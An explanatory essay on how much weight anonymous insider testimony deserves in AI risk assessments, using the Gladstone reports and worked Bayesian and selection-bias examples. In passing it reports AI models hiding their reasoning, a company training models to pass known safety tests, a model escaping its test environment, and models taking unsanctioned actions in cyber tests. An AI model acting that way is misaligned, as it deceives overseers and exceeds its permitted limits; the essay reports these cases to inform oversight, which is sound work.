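# Anonymous insider interviews as evidence in AI risk assessments

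## Why risk assessors interview AI company staff in confidence

In an insider interview, a current or former employee or contractor of an artificial intelligence (AI) company tells a risk assessor something that is not public, usually on condition that the assessor withholds their name. These interviews inform risk assessments, which are formal documents in which a government, a developer or an outside organisation judges how dangerous an AI system or company practice is. A 2024 report for the US State Department drew on such interviews, and some developers now cite surveys of their own staff in their risk reports. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, interviewed roughly 15 employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Readers of these documents can rarely repeat the interviews, so they need another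 way to judge how far to trust the testimony.

### What staff know and outsiders do not

AI companies run more than the models they sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, lists some of the rest: versions saved partway through training, research models, previews for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

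Companies also use internal models for AI research, and outsiders lack even basic facts about this use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) drew up questions for developers to answer, such as how long the models run without a human steering them, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requests information on how developers use their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a developer should disclose about internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed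 Doors* (2025) suggests that companies could run internal systems under fewer safety constraints than public ones, but acknowledges that this is speculative because outsiders have so little insight. An employee could probably say quickly whether it is true of their own team.

According to Brundage and colleagues, published test results also rarely give the precise test conditions or show whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that public databases of AI incidents do not track near misses, which are incidents that could have done harm but did not. Public information about security is even more limited. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two leading companies that have had research secrets stolen, and they think many similar cases probably never became public.

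How a company makes decisions is perhaps the hardest thing to learn from its documents. A release checklist sets out what staff should do before a launch, but a team with a deadline may do something else. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor verifies. In the lightest grade, which typically takes a few weeks, auditors accept the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect a gap between the documents and actual practice. In the next grade, they spend months and interview people in the safety, security, policy and product teams to learn how decisions are made in practice. If those interviews reveal a habit of cutting corners, the auditor may learn where to look for weak safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for access to the organisation as well as the model, because how dangerous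 a model is often depends on how the company handles it, and an outsider who tests only the finished version sees little of that. This handling includes whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when a model behaves worryingly.

A dispute at OpenAI shows the difference between policy and practice. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had given its safety testers just days to evaluate recent models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* summarise the story, and City AM adds that testers had six months for GPT-4. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson referred to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its written policy for managing severe risks, which does not show how long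 the testers had.

Insiders also have gaps in what they know about their company. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" inside the company, and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised". An interview with such a person gives an assessor one team's view of the company.

### Who wants the knowledge and where it goes

Governments want information about the risks of AI models so that they can set rules for systems they did not build. Insurers, investors and business customers want it because they carry part of the risk. Developers publish some of it in system cards, which describe a model's properties and dangers. More goes into confidential reports to regulators, developers' risk reports and outside assessments such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

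Developers have reasons to withhold much of the detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to let evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. This helps, but readers still can't see all the evidence. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers of such a document are in much the same position as readers of an unnamed source, because they have only a conclusion and a description of how someone else reached it.

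### Named, confidential, anonymous and off the record

Readers can best assess a source when she is named. They can find out whether she held the job she describes, whether she worked on the model in question, what she has said before and what she stands to gain. Other people who were there can contradict her publicly, and her reputation suffers if they turn out to be right.

A confidential source is someone whose identity the interviewer knows but withholds from readers, from the employer or from both. The interviewer can make all the checks just described, but the reader has to trust that she did. The reader gets only a description of the source, which may be thin. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and listed them without names. Seven entries give the same description, research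 scientist at a frontier AI company, so a reader cannot tell whether those seven people work for one company or several. Withholding a name from readers also does not protect a source from an employer who arranged the interview.

Field and colleagues call all these sources anonymous, as most people would. Strictly, an anonymous source is one whose identity even the interviewer does not know, such as the writer of an unsigned letter or tip-line message. Nobody can check whether the writer works at the company, or whether five messages come from five people. People can check only the content, for instance whether it includes a date or file name that only an insider would have.

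"Off the record" describes what the interviewer may do with a statement, whoever made it. The Associated Press (AP) tells its reporters that they may not publish off-the-record information. They may publish "background" information on terms they negotiate with the source, generally describing the source's position instead of giving a name. A journalism textbook from Oxford University Press lists a category between the two, "deep background", which usually means that the reporter may use the information but not attribute it to anyone. AP also warns that people understand these phrases differently, and wants reporters to settle the ground rules before the interview begins. In a risk assessment, an off-the-record remark may lead the assessor to a document that she can cite. It may also just shift her judgment, in which case readers can't check the remark or know that it existed.

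### Existence claims, prevalence claims and forecasts

Insiders make different kinds of claims, and one article or interview often mixes them. Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources, that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely. This is an existence claim, a claim that something happened or exists. She also made a prevalence claim, a claim about how common something is, when she wrote that "many employees" no longer believe these models can be safely released. One researcher made a forecast, telling her that if companies go on to build models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

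One person can establish that something happened at an AI company, such as a skipped test, provided that she was in a position to see it, understood it and is honest. News organisations have similar rules. AP, for example, allows unnamed sources only when they are credible and have direct knowledge, and when it can't get the information any other way. But one person can't establish that nobody at the company ever skipped a test, because a researcher who says so can vouch only for the tests he knows about.

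An interviewee who knows only her own opinion and those of her close colleagues cannot say what fraction of the staff shares a view. Mills's sources also included people outside the two companies, which together employ thousands. "Many" may well be right, but two dozen interviews cannot show whether it means a twentieth of the staff or most of them.

Of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study, 20 (80%) named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. But the researchers had invited 182 people, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11%, if all those who did not take part disagree with the 20, to 97%, if they all agree. The 182 were not a random sample of AI researchers, let alone of company staff, and only 11 of the 25 participants worked or had worked at a frontier company.

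Forecasts concern events that nobody has seen yet. Insiders have better information about the present, which should help, but people with similar access disagree. Some of the insiders in Mills's article think the problem of controlling the most advanced models can be fixed, and others want companies to stop training new ones. Among the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. An assessor can learn more from a forecast by asking the insider for the reasons behind it. These will often include a claim that something exists, such as a test result, which she can investigate.

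### The likelihood ratio

In an invented example of how far one statement should move an assessor, a researcher tells her that his company cut a required pre-release test from four weeks to one. Before the interview, she put the chance of such a cut at 10%. She thinks that if the company did cut the test, there is a 60% chance that a researcher in his position would tell her, since he might not know about it or might not dare to say. If the company did not cut it, she thinks there is a 10% chance that she would hear the same statement, because people misunderstand things, repeat rumours and bear grudges.

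The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. It says how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false, and here it is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. Among 100 companies like this one, ten would have cut the test, and the researcher would say so at six of them. The researcher would also say so at nine of the 90 companies that had not cut it. The assessor would therefore hear the statement at 15 companies, and it would be true at six of them. At 40%, she should not write that the company cut the test, but she has good reason to ask for the test records.

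The ratio also shows why one good witness can largely settle an existence claim. Suppose the researcher ran the test himself, so that he could hardly be mistaken about its length, and the probability of a false statement drops to 0.005. The ratio is now 120, and the assessor's estimate rises to 93%. One witness is much weaker evidence for a prevalence claim. Suppose she wants to know whether 70% of the safety staff think testing is inadequate, or only 30%, and gives the higher figure a 10% chance. She picks one person at random, who honestly tells her he thinks it is inadequate. The ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, and her estimate rises to 21%. A more honest or better-informed witness would not help, because he can only report his own opinion. She needs to interview more people and choose them well.

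In practice, the assessor guesses the 0.6 and the 0.1, and a small error in the lower number can change the result a good deal. If it should have been 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the posterior is 25%. Selection, pressure and motive, the usual worries about insider testimony, are all reasons these two estimates could be wrong.

The strength of the evidence depends first on selection, meaning how the researcher came to be interviewed. The original figures apply if the assessor picked one researcher and asked him. But she might instead learn only that at least one of ten researchers made the claim, each acting independently and with the same probabilities of making it, 0.6 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. At least one of them was almost certain to make the claim if it is true, but the probability was still 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, if it is false. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to about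 1.5 and the posterior to 15%, although the researcher she spoke to may be just as honest.

Pressure mostly makes people less likely to speak. If fear of dismissal lowers the probability that a researcher mentions a real cut from 0.6 to 0.2, but does not discourage people who repeat false rumours, the ratio falls to 2 and the posterior to 18%. If fear halves both probabilities, to 0.3 and 0.05, the ratio stays at 6 and a statement is as strong evidence as before, but the assessor learns less from silence. With the original figures, a researcher's silence about a cut lowers the assessor's estimate from 10% to just under 5%. With the halved figures, it lowers the estimate only to about 8%.

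A researcher's motives can make a claim weaker or stronger evidence. A researcher who hopes the assessment will lead to stricter rules may make the claim on less evidence. If that raises the probability of making it to 0.9 when it is true and 0.3 when it is false, the ratio is 3, and an assessor who started at 10% should move to 25%. A researcher who owns shares in the company and is proud of its safety record will seldom make the claim. If his probabilities are 0.3 and 0.02, the ratio is 15, and the assessor should move from 10% to more than 60%.

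## The 2024 report for the US State Department

In October 2022, a State Department bureau that deals with threats such as chemical and nuclear weapons invited bids for a report on AI to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials on the technology, won the $250,000 contract, according to Perrigo (2024), who broke the story in *Time* magazine. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had founded AI start-ups, wrote the report with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. They worked for more than a year, delivered 247 pages to the department in February 2024 and released the report on 11 March.

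*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warns that people could turn advanced AI into a weapon or lose control of it. It calls for a new federal agency with the power to license AI development. It proposes a limit on computing power above which training a model would be illegal, and suggests that publishing the inner workings of powerful models might carry a jail sentence.

The report's first page has a disclaimer that the authors' views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State". In June 2024 the department told The Washington Times (2024) that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" it might use. The government paid for the report but did not endorse it, and neither statement shows whether anyone at the department checked what the AI company staff had said.

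### Who the 200 people were

The report's executive summary describes conversations with "over two hundred stakeholders". It lists officials in the US, British and Canadian governments, major cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. It does not give the number of people in each group, so the number of insiders could be 20 or 100. News coverage sometimes described the mix of interviewees less fully. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, Krietzberg's article for the financial news site TheStreet, described more than 200 interviews with AI researchers, leading labs and prominent executives, and left out the government officials.

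The summary also leaves out how the authors found the people they interviewed. Jeremie Harris explained some of this in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview published after the report. He said the authors already knew who the field's main contributors were, had spoken to many of them personally, and had friends at the leading companies, including OpenAI. He also said they tried to reach every group with an informed opinion, including people sceptical of AI risk, and spoke to executives and members of policy, safety and capabilities teams.

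Some sources seem to have contacted the authors first. Edouard Harris wrote on X that many technical researchers "came forward on condition of anonymity". His brother told *Time* that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe. Worried researchers had more reason to come forward than contented ones, so estimates based on these interviews may overstate how many staff are worried.

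The staff spoke confidentially, and the authors named neither them nor their companies. This protected the sources but left no company with a specific accusation to answer. When The Washington Times asked Google DeepMind about Gladstone's findings, the company replied that it took security seriously.

### What the unnamed staff reported

The most specific accusation concerns safety tests. According to Perrigo's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (2024), an expert with "direct knowledge" of one company's practices judged that the company was gaming its tests by using advance knowledge of the questions to train a model to pass. Such training may teach the model to hide a dangerous behaviour without removing it. The claim is only that the practice exists, and the description of the source gives some reason to believe it. An outsider could look for the practice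 by writing new questions and comparing the scores with those on the old ones. But readers do not know which company to test, and a lower score on new questions could also mean that the old ones had entered the training data by accident.

Another person worried that their company had too few measures in place to stop a future AI system from escaping its control, although the company expected to build human-level AI soon. An assessor could establish from internal documents what measures the company had, but whether they would be enough is a forecast about a system that nobody had built. The company's belief that human-level AI was near is the easiest claim to check, since the leading companies had said so publicly.

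A third employee described what the authors call a "lax approach to safety" and attributed it to the company's wish not to slow its work. This is also an existence claim about one company, but readers can do almost nothing to check it, because "lax" is the authors' summary and they mention no specific incident, such as a skipped test or an overruled objection.

The authors go further on security, writing that "many" technical staff privately judge the defences at "many" leading companies to be too weak to stop a skilled attacker from stealing their technology. They don't say how many staff or how many companies. They also predict that, without government help, attempts to steal models would probably succeed, "if they have not already".

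In one story that became well known, a researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because everything it did was "probably" being spied on. The joke is decent evidence that some staff thought security was poor, but much weaker evidence of spying, since "probably" suggests that the researcher did not know of any. Another story passed through several people before it reached print. An insider told Edouard Harris about a conversation in which a security official had assured an AI worker that China could not have stolen the company's work, since no Chinese model of similar quality had appeared. Harris then told The Washington Times. If the official's original statement was more careful, the qualifications could have been lost at any of these steps.

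Of the report's claims, those about leaders' incentives depend least on unnamed staff. Perrigo reports that many safety workers were concerned about how incentives shaped executives' decisions. The number of workers is again unknown, but readers can examine the incentives directly. The first company to build human-level AI might take most of the profit, so each company has a reason to hurry. RAND, a research organisation that studied ways to improve security at AI companies, also found that competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation. Insiders could have added an account of a particular decision in which a company put money ahead of safety, but the concerns that Perrigo quotes are general.

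### The poll about 2024

In December 2023 the authors asked what they called "a handful" of researchers to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, reproduced Edouard Harris's account, which says they asked for the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. Krietzberg, who read the full report, writes that they asked for the odds of AI leading to "global and irreversible effects". The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Harris later wrote on X that the authors had asked "5-10" people.

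With a sample like this, the poll supports only the claim that at least one researcher with technical knowledge thought the chance was as high as 20%, and that nobody polled put it below 4%. It cannot be used to estimate an average for AI researchers or for the staff of any company. The range also doesn't show how the answers were distributed among the people polled. Nine answers of 4% and one of 20% would have produced the same range as an even spread.

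Harris called the 20% "slightly more anomalous" but said that the people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers "in every case". That could mean that better-informed people were more worried. How much weight the pattern deserves depends on how many people were in each group, which Harris did not say in that comment. If two of five respondents worked on the most advanced systems, they would give the two highest numbers by chance one time in ten. If five of ten did, they would give the five highest by chance only one time in 252.

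The absence of an AI catastrophe in 2024 is only weak evidence against the answers. Suppose the researchers were predicting a catastrophe within the year. A year without one was 80% likely if the true chance of catastrophe was 20%, and 96% likely if it was 4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.96 / 0.80 = 1.2 in favour of the lower figure. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now put about 55% on the lower one.

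The question as Harris gave it cannot be scored, because the world could have ended up "on a path" to catastrophe in 2024 and not reach it until 2030. A researcher who answered 20% might say today that this happened, a colleague could disagree, and neither could prove it. The wording that Krietzberg quotes has a different problem, because AI could have global and irreversible effects on how people work without causing a catastrophe. The authors could have avoided both problems by specifying a date and either a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

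A larger sample would not have fixed the wording, and critics fault large surveys too. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey might have been biased toward an alarmist perspective.

### Critics and replies

Some critics thought the interviews hardly counted as a survey. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment to the technology news site VentureBeat, but said that a post on X summed up his view. Someone had commented on the post that a Twitter poll would give more representative data. A poll would have drawn more answers, but nobody would have checked the respondents' jobs. The authors knew whom they were asking, but they were wrong to publish the result as a range of probabilities when they had so few answers.

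Mowshowitz's criticism carries more weight because he agreed with most of the report's conclusions. He thought the report was useful for readers new to the subject but failed to persuade an informed sceptic. Such a reader would want to know what share of the staff interviewed had raised each concern, and what the others said. Without that information, the reader can't rule out that the authors quoted only the few most worried people they met.

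David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats", and he liked some of its recommendations. Krietzberg objected that the authors had based their case on human-level AI, which did not exist. They had partly conceded this, writing that there was no direct evidence that such a system would be dangerous, or that it would be safe. This is a fair criticism of the argument about losing control, but it has no bearing on whether a company had weak security in 2023, which its staff could see for themselves.

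The authors also held strong views before they started. They told VentureBeat that they began to worry about AI in 2019, became seriously concerned in 2020 after OpenAI released GPT-3, and left their own AI company to look into the risks. Edouard Harris replied that they had "concerns, but no preconceptions" and had looked for reasons to change their minds. Jeremie Harris pointed out that they had interviewed sceptics and asked government weapons experts to attack their analysis and recommendations. These precautions were sensible, but while the weapons experts could find faults in the reasoning, they could not know whether an AI researcher's story about his employer was true, or which stories the authors had left out.

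Beall's next job drew the most suspicion. He had left Gladstone to start a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise unlimited sums. It launched on the day the report came out and aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the committee was entirely independent of Gladstone and that his firm had no part in the timing. He added that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Beall himself connected the two when he praised the report and said "now, the real work begins".

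Beall, who helped to write the report, wanted a law passed, and the confidential testimony could help him achieve that. He may still have reported accurately what his sources told him, but readers depend on the authors to choose and summarise the testimony. Gladstone also had a commercial interest. As Perrigo noted, the authors recommend that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI, and Gladstone's business was briefing officials about AI.

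### The 2025 report on a superintelligence project

In April 2025 the brothers published a second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), on how the US government could run a project to build AI far more capable than people without China stealing or sabotaging it. They interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data centre executives, constitutional lawyers, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies. Again they do not say how many interviewees came from AI companies. They also removed sensitive passages from the public version, so readers have neither the source nor the details for some claims.

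In some places the authors describe their sources better than before. They identify several people as former OpenAI researchers, so readers know which company a claim is about. One of these researchers disagreed with the authors' view that executives underestimate foreign spying. He thought OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and did not care, because better security would make them lose their lead. The authors print his objection in a footnote, along with his admission that it was "just my guess" and that he had no direct knowledge of the leaders' thinking, so readers can weigh it accordingly. Few of the other quotations include this much context.

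OpenAI had a chance to answer one accusation. A former researcher had told the authors about two weaknesses that could let an attacker steal the company's models. He said staff had reported one of them on the company's internal messaging system, but it stayed unfixed for months. When Perrigo asked OpenAI about this for *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a spokesperson said it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to" but that they seemed outdated. The authors had good reason not to publish instructions for an attack, but without the details OpenAI could not rebut the claim and nobody could press the company for a specific answer. An assessor with access to the messages could probably have checked the claim quickly.

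The brothers also write that the "Silicon Valley gossip mill" is a surprisingly reliable guide to what AI companies will do next. Even if it is, gossip makes it harder to tell how many independent sources there are. If five researchers are repeating the same rumour, interviewing all five will add little to interviewing one.

### How the claims and recommendations have fared

The government has not followed the report's main recommendations. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at a Washington think tank, had told *Time* that a ban on large training runs was extremely unlikely, and he was right. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a policy that has moved in the opposite direction. The administration has looked for rules that hinder AI, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A partial exception is the report's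 proposal for an "AI Observatory" to keep the government informed about advanced AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, which would do part of that job. Governments reject advice for many reasons, so their response to the recommendations is little evidence of whether the insiders were right.

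Harris and Harris said in 2025 that the insiders' security concerns "were justified". They cite Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and the theft of a key to Microsoft's cloud services. These cases support the general worry that foreign spies target AI companies and sometimes succeed, but they do not confirm the most serious claim the brothers attribute to their earlier sources, that foreign states were "regularly" stealing trained models. In 2024 the brothers had written only that such thefts were likely to succeed "if they have not already". A reader can't tell whether the insiders had told the brothers more than they first published or whether the claim became stronger when they repeated it.

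Later events have given more support to the worry about containment. Perrigo describes a test, cited in the 2025 report, in which an OpenAI model met a fault in the test software, found a weakness in the machine it was running on and broke out of the test environment to finish its task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, and Claude treated real systems as part of an exercise. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a finding that few leading companies have published plans for shutting down a model that resists control. This evidence makes the employee's complaint more plausible, but it can't confirm what one unnamed company had in place in 2023.

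An open letter about the automation of AI research now gives better evidence of how many staff are worried. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later put the number at about 1,337. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" this work. Concern about the speed of AI development therefore extends well beyond a few of Gladstone's contacts. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also endorsed the letter, so signing it did not necessarily mean disagreeing with one's employer. Signatories may also have no complaint about their company's security.

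According to the 2025 report, insiders also told the brothers that AI had written as much as 50% of their company's code as of February 2025, and that they expected 75% by the end of the year. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, so the insiders were right about the direction. The 75% forecast is harder to judge, because Harris and Harris do not name the companies or explain how the insiders counted code that an AI drafted and an engineer rewrote.

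## Who speaks to assessors and who stays silent

Gladstone interviewed people it already knew and people who came to it. Readers of such interviews need to know how the interviewees differ from the rest of the staff. An employee's view reaches print only if the assessor can find her, she knows something about the matter, she is invited and accepts, and the author decides to quote her. Worried and contented staff may drop out at different rates at each stage.

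### From joining the company to appearing in print

People who think building advanced AI is reckless mostly do not apply for jobs building it, and some employees who come to think so leave. Saunders (2024) told the US Senate that he resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions by themselves. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried, then 50 of them leave and recruits who are not worried replace them. The share of worried staff falls from 20% to 15%, although the company is no safer. An assessor who interviews only current staff would see an apparent improvement. Interviewing only former staff has the opposite problem, because the assessor may meet nobody who is content.

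Few of the remaining staff know about any particular event. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google's whole AI responsibility team had 90 people when the company moved to transfer it out of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. If five people in a company of 1,000 saw a skipped test, an assessor who interviews 50 staff at random has only a 23% chance of meeting any of them. To investigate a claim that something happened, she should seek out the people who were in a position to know.

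Whom an assessor interviews depends on how she finds people. If she works through friends, she meets people who share her friends' concerns. If a manager draws up the list, he can leave off an engineer who objected to the last release. If she calls for volunteers, as METR has done, staff decide whether to take part, and those with something to say are more likely to reply.

The author then chooses what to print, and a vivid complaint is more interesting to read than a remark that security seemed adequate. Field and colleagues, who held their interviews in August and September 2025, give readers some protection by numbering the participants. Their paper twice quotes a prediction that a company will train a powerful model and then not release it, and the numbers show that both quotations come from Participant 18. Without the numbers, the quotations would look like two researchers agreeing.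 Participants could also review their quotes before publication, which probably made some of them more willing to talk but also let them soften what they had said.

### What keeps staff silent

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They said whistleblower laws gave them little help because these laws focus on illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies not to forbid or punish criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They accepted that employees should use such a channel first, but wanted employees to be free to go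 public if it failed or did not exist.

The signatures show that former employees felt more able to speak openly than current ones. Six of the eight former employees gave their names. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did so, and the other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) correctly reported that about half the signatories were anonymous, but that figure does not separate current from former employees. An assessor who accepted only named sources would have heard from six former employees and only one current employee.

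Two kinds of contract term can stop staff from talking to assessors. A nondisclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information, such as an unpublished test result, while a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even without revealing anything secret. If a company waives only the nondisclosure agreement for an assessor's interviews, staff may feel free to describe a test but not to say that it was badly run.

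Money also affects who speaks. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years. An employee who loses her job usually loses any unvested shares. Quartz reported at the time of the letter that OpenAI staff who refused to sign confidentiality agreements lost their equity. The signatories asked companies not to punish criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit", wording that would protect only shares that have already vested.

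A researcher who gets a reputation for talking to assessors has few other places to work. Field and colleagues count only five frontier AI companies: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If she falls out with one, four remain, and managers there may know her former boss.

In a small team, withholding a name may not hide the source. If four people attended the meeting at which a manager cancelled a test, anyone who describes the meeting narrows the search to four, and the manager was probably one of them. The assessor can protect the source by leaving out the details, as the Gladstone report did, but readers then have less reason to believe the claim. The people who know most about an event are often the easiest to identify, so fear may silence them more than it silences colleagues who have only heard rumours.

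### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Contracts were still in dispute in late 2026. Staff at Google DeepMind have asked their managers to remove a non-disparagement clause that binds them even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *Google DeepMind researchers want out of NDA to discuss AI risks*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report. The company told the *Post* that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It has begun to drop the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. One unnamed employee thought that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

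Google's promise helps former staff most. Current staff remain bound by the old contracts, and the promise does not free anyone from the duty to keep secrets. If it has any effect, it will probably make former employees more willing to talk while current ones stay as cautious as before. An assessor might then hear more criticism from DeepMind in 2027 than in 2026 even if the number of worried staff stayed the same.

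Some people speak despite the risk, often after trying to change things from inside. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Breese (2026) describes Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel. Liguori wrote to her colleagues, asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting and signed a petition with more than 600 others. A senior manager refused the discussion, and the petition did not stop a later contract with the Pentagon. She resigned in October 2026 and spoke publicly before Google promised not to enforce the clause. She said she had been prepared for dismissal, but "being sued by Google is different".

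Liguori worked on electricity grids, and she complained about military use of Google's technology. Many of her colleagues have similar reasons for speaking. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that concern about Gaza prompted much of the campaign for a union at DeepMind's London office of about 1,200 staff. If people there are eager to talk, an assessor of model safety should ask what worries them, since they may know no more about safety tests than their silent colleagues.

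If "dozens" means 24 to 96 people, and all of them worked in London, then 2% to 8% of the office took part in the internal discussion. The others may have stayed out of it because they were content, busy or afraid.

### How selection changes the share of worried staff

A simple formula shows how much these differences matter. Let q be the share of staff who are worried, a the proportion of worried staff who talk to the assessor, and b the proportion of unworried staff who do. Worried people who talk then make up qa of the whole staff, and unworried people who talk make up (1 − q)b. Therefore

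share of worried people among those who talk = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose that 20% of a company's 1,000 employees are worried, and that 30% of the worried employees talk to an assessor but only 5% of the others do. The assessor hears from 60 of the 200 worried employees and 40 of the 800 unworried ones. Even if they are all honest, 60% of the people she meets are worried, three times the share in the whole company.

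If the company recruits the volunteers, worried staff can be underrepresented instead. Managers may ask people they trust, and worried staff may suspect that the company will learn what they said. If 5% of the same 200 worried staff and 20% of the 800 others take part, the assessor interviews 10 worried people and 160 unworried ones. Only about 6% of her interviewees are worried, compared with 20% of the staff.

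The odds that an interviewee is worried equal the odds for the whole staff multiplied by a/b, so only the ratio of a to b affects the result. In the first example, the staff odds are 1 to 4 and the ratio is 6, which gives odds of 6 to 4, or 60%. More interviews do not help if the ratio stays the same. An assessor who persuaded twice as many people in each group to talk would still find that 60% of interviewees were worried, and might trust the figure more because it came from 200 people.

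Small biases at each step of selection also multiply, so the final set of sources can be badly skewed even if no single step is. Suppose a worried employee is twice as likely as an unworried one to be invited to an interview, twice as likely to accept if invited, and twice as likely to be quoted if interviewed. Worried employees are then eight times as likely to be quoted, and if they make up 20% of the staff, they will make up about 67% of the quoted sources.

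An assessor can estimate the true share of worried staff from the share among her interviewees by assuming how likely worried staff were to talk compared with their colleagues. If 60% of her interviewees are worried and she thinks worried staff were twice as likely to talk, the true share is about 43%. If they were ten times as likely, it is about 13%. But if the company chose the interviewees and worried staff were only a quarter as likely to take part, it is about 86%. Widespread worry among people the company picked should therefore alarm her more than the same level of worry among people who contacted her. She will seldom know the ratio, but she can publish the range she thinks plausible and the true share implied by each end.

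### Worst-case bounds

Readers who do not want to guess the ratio can calculate worst-case bounds, like the 11% and 97% for the researchers Field and colleagues invited. If an assessor interviews 50 of a company's 1,000 staff and 30 of them are worried, the true share of worried staff could be anywhere from 3% (30 out of 1,000) to 98% (980 out of 1,000).

The gap between the bounds equals the share of staff the assessor has not heard from, which here is 95%. She can narrow it by interviewing more people or by asking about a smaller group. For example, if she interviewed 60 members of a 90-person safety team and found 36 who were worried, the true share of worried members would be between 40% and 73%, which is a useful result. The safety team's opinion of the safety tests may also be more informative than the sales department's.

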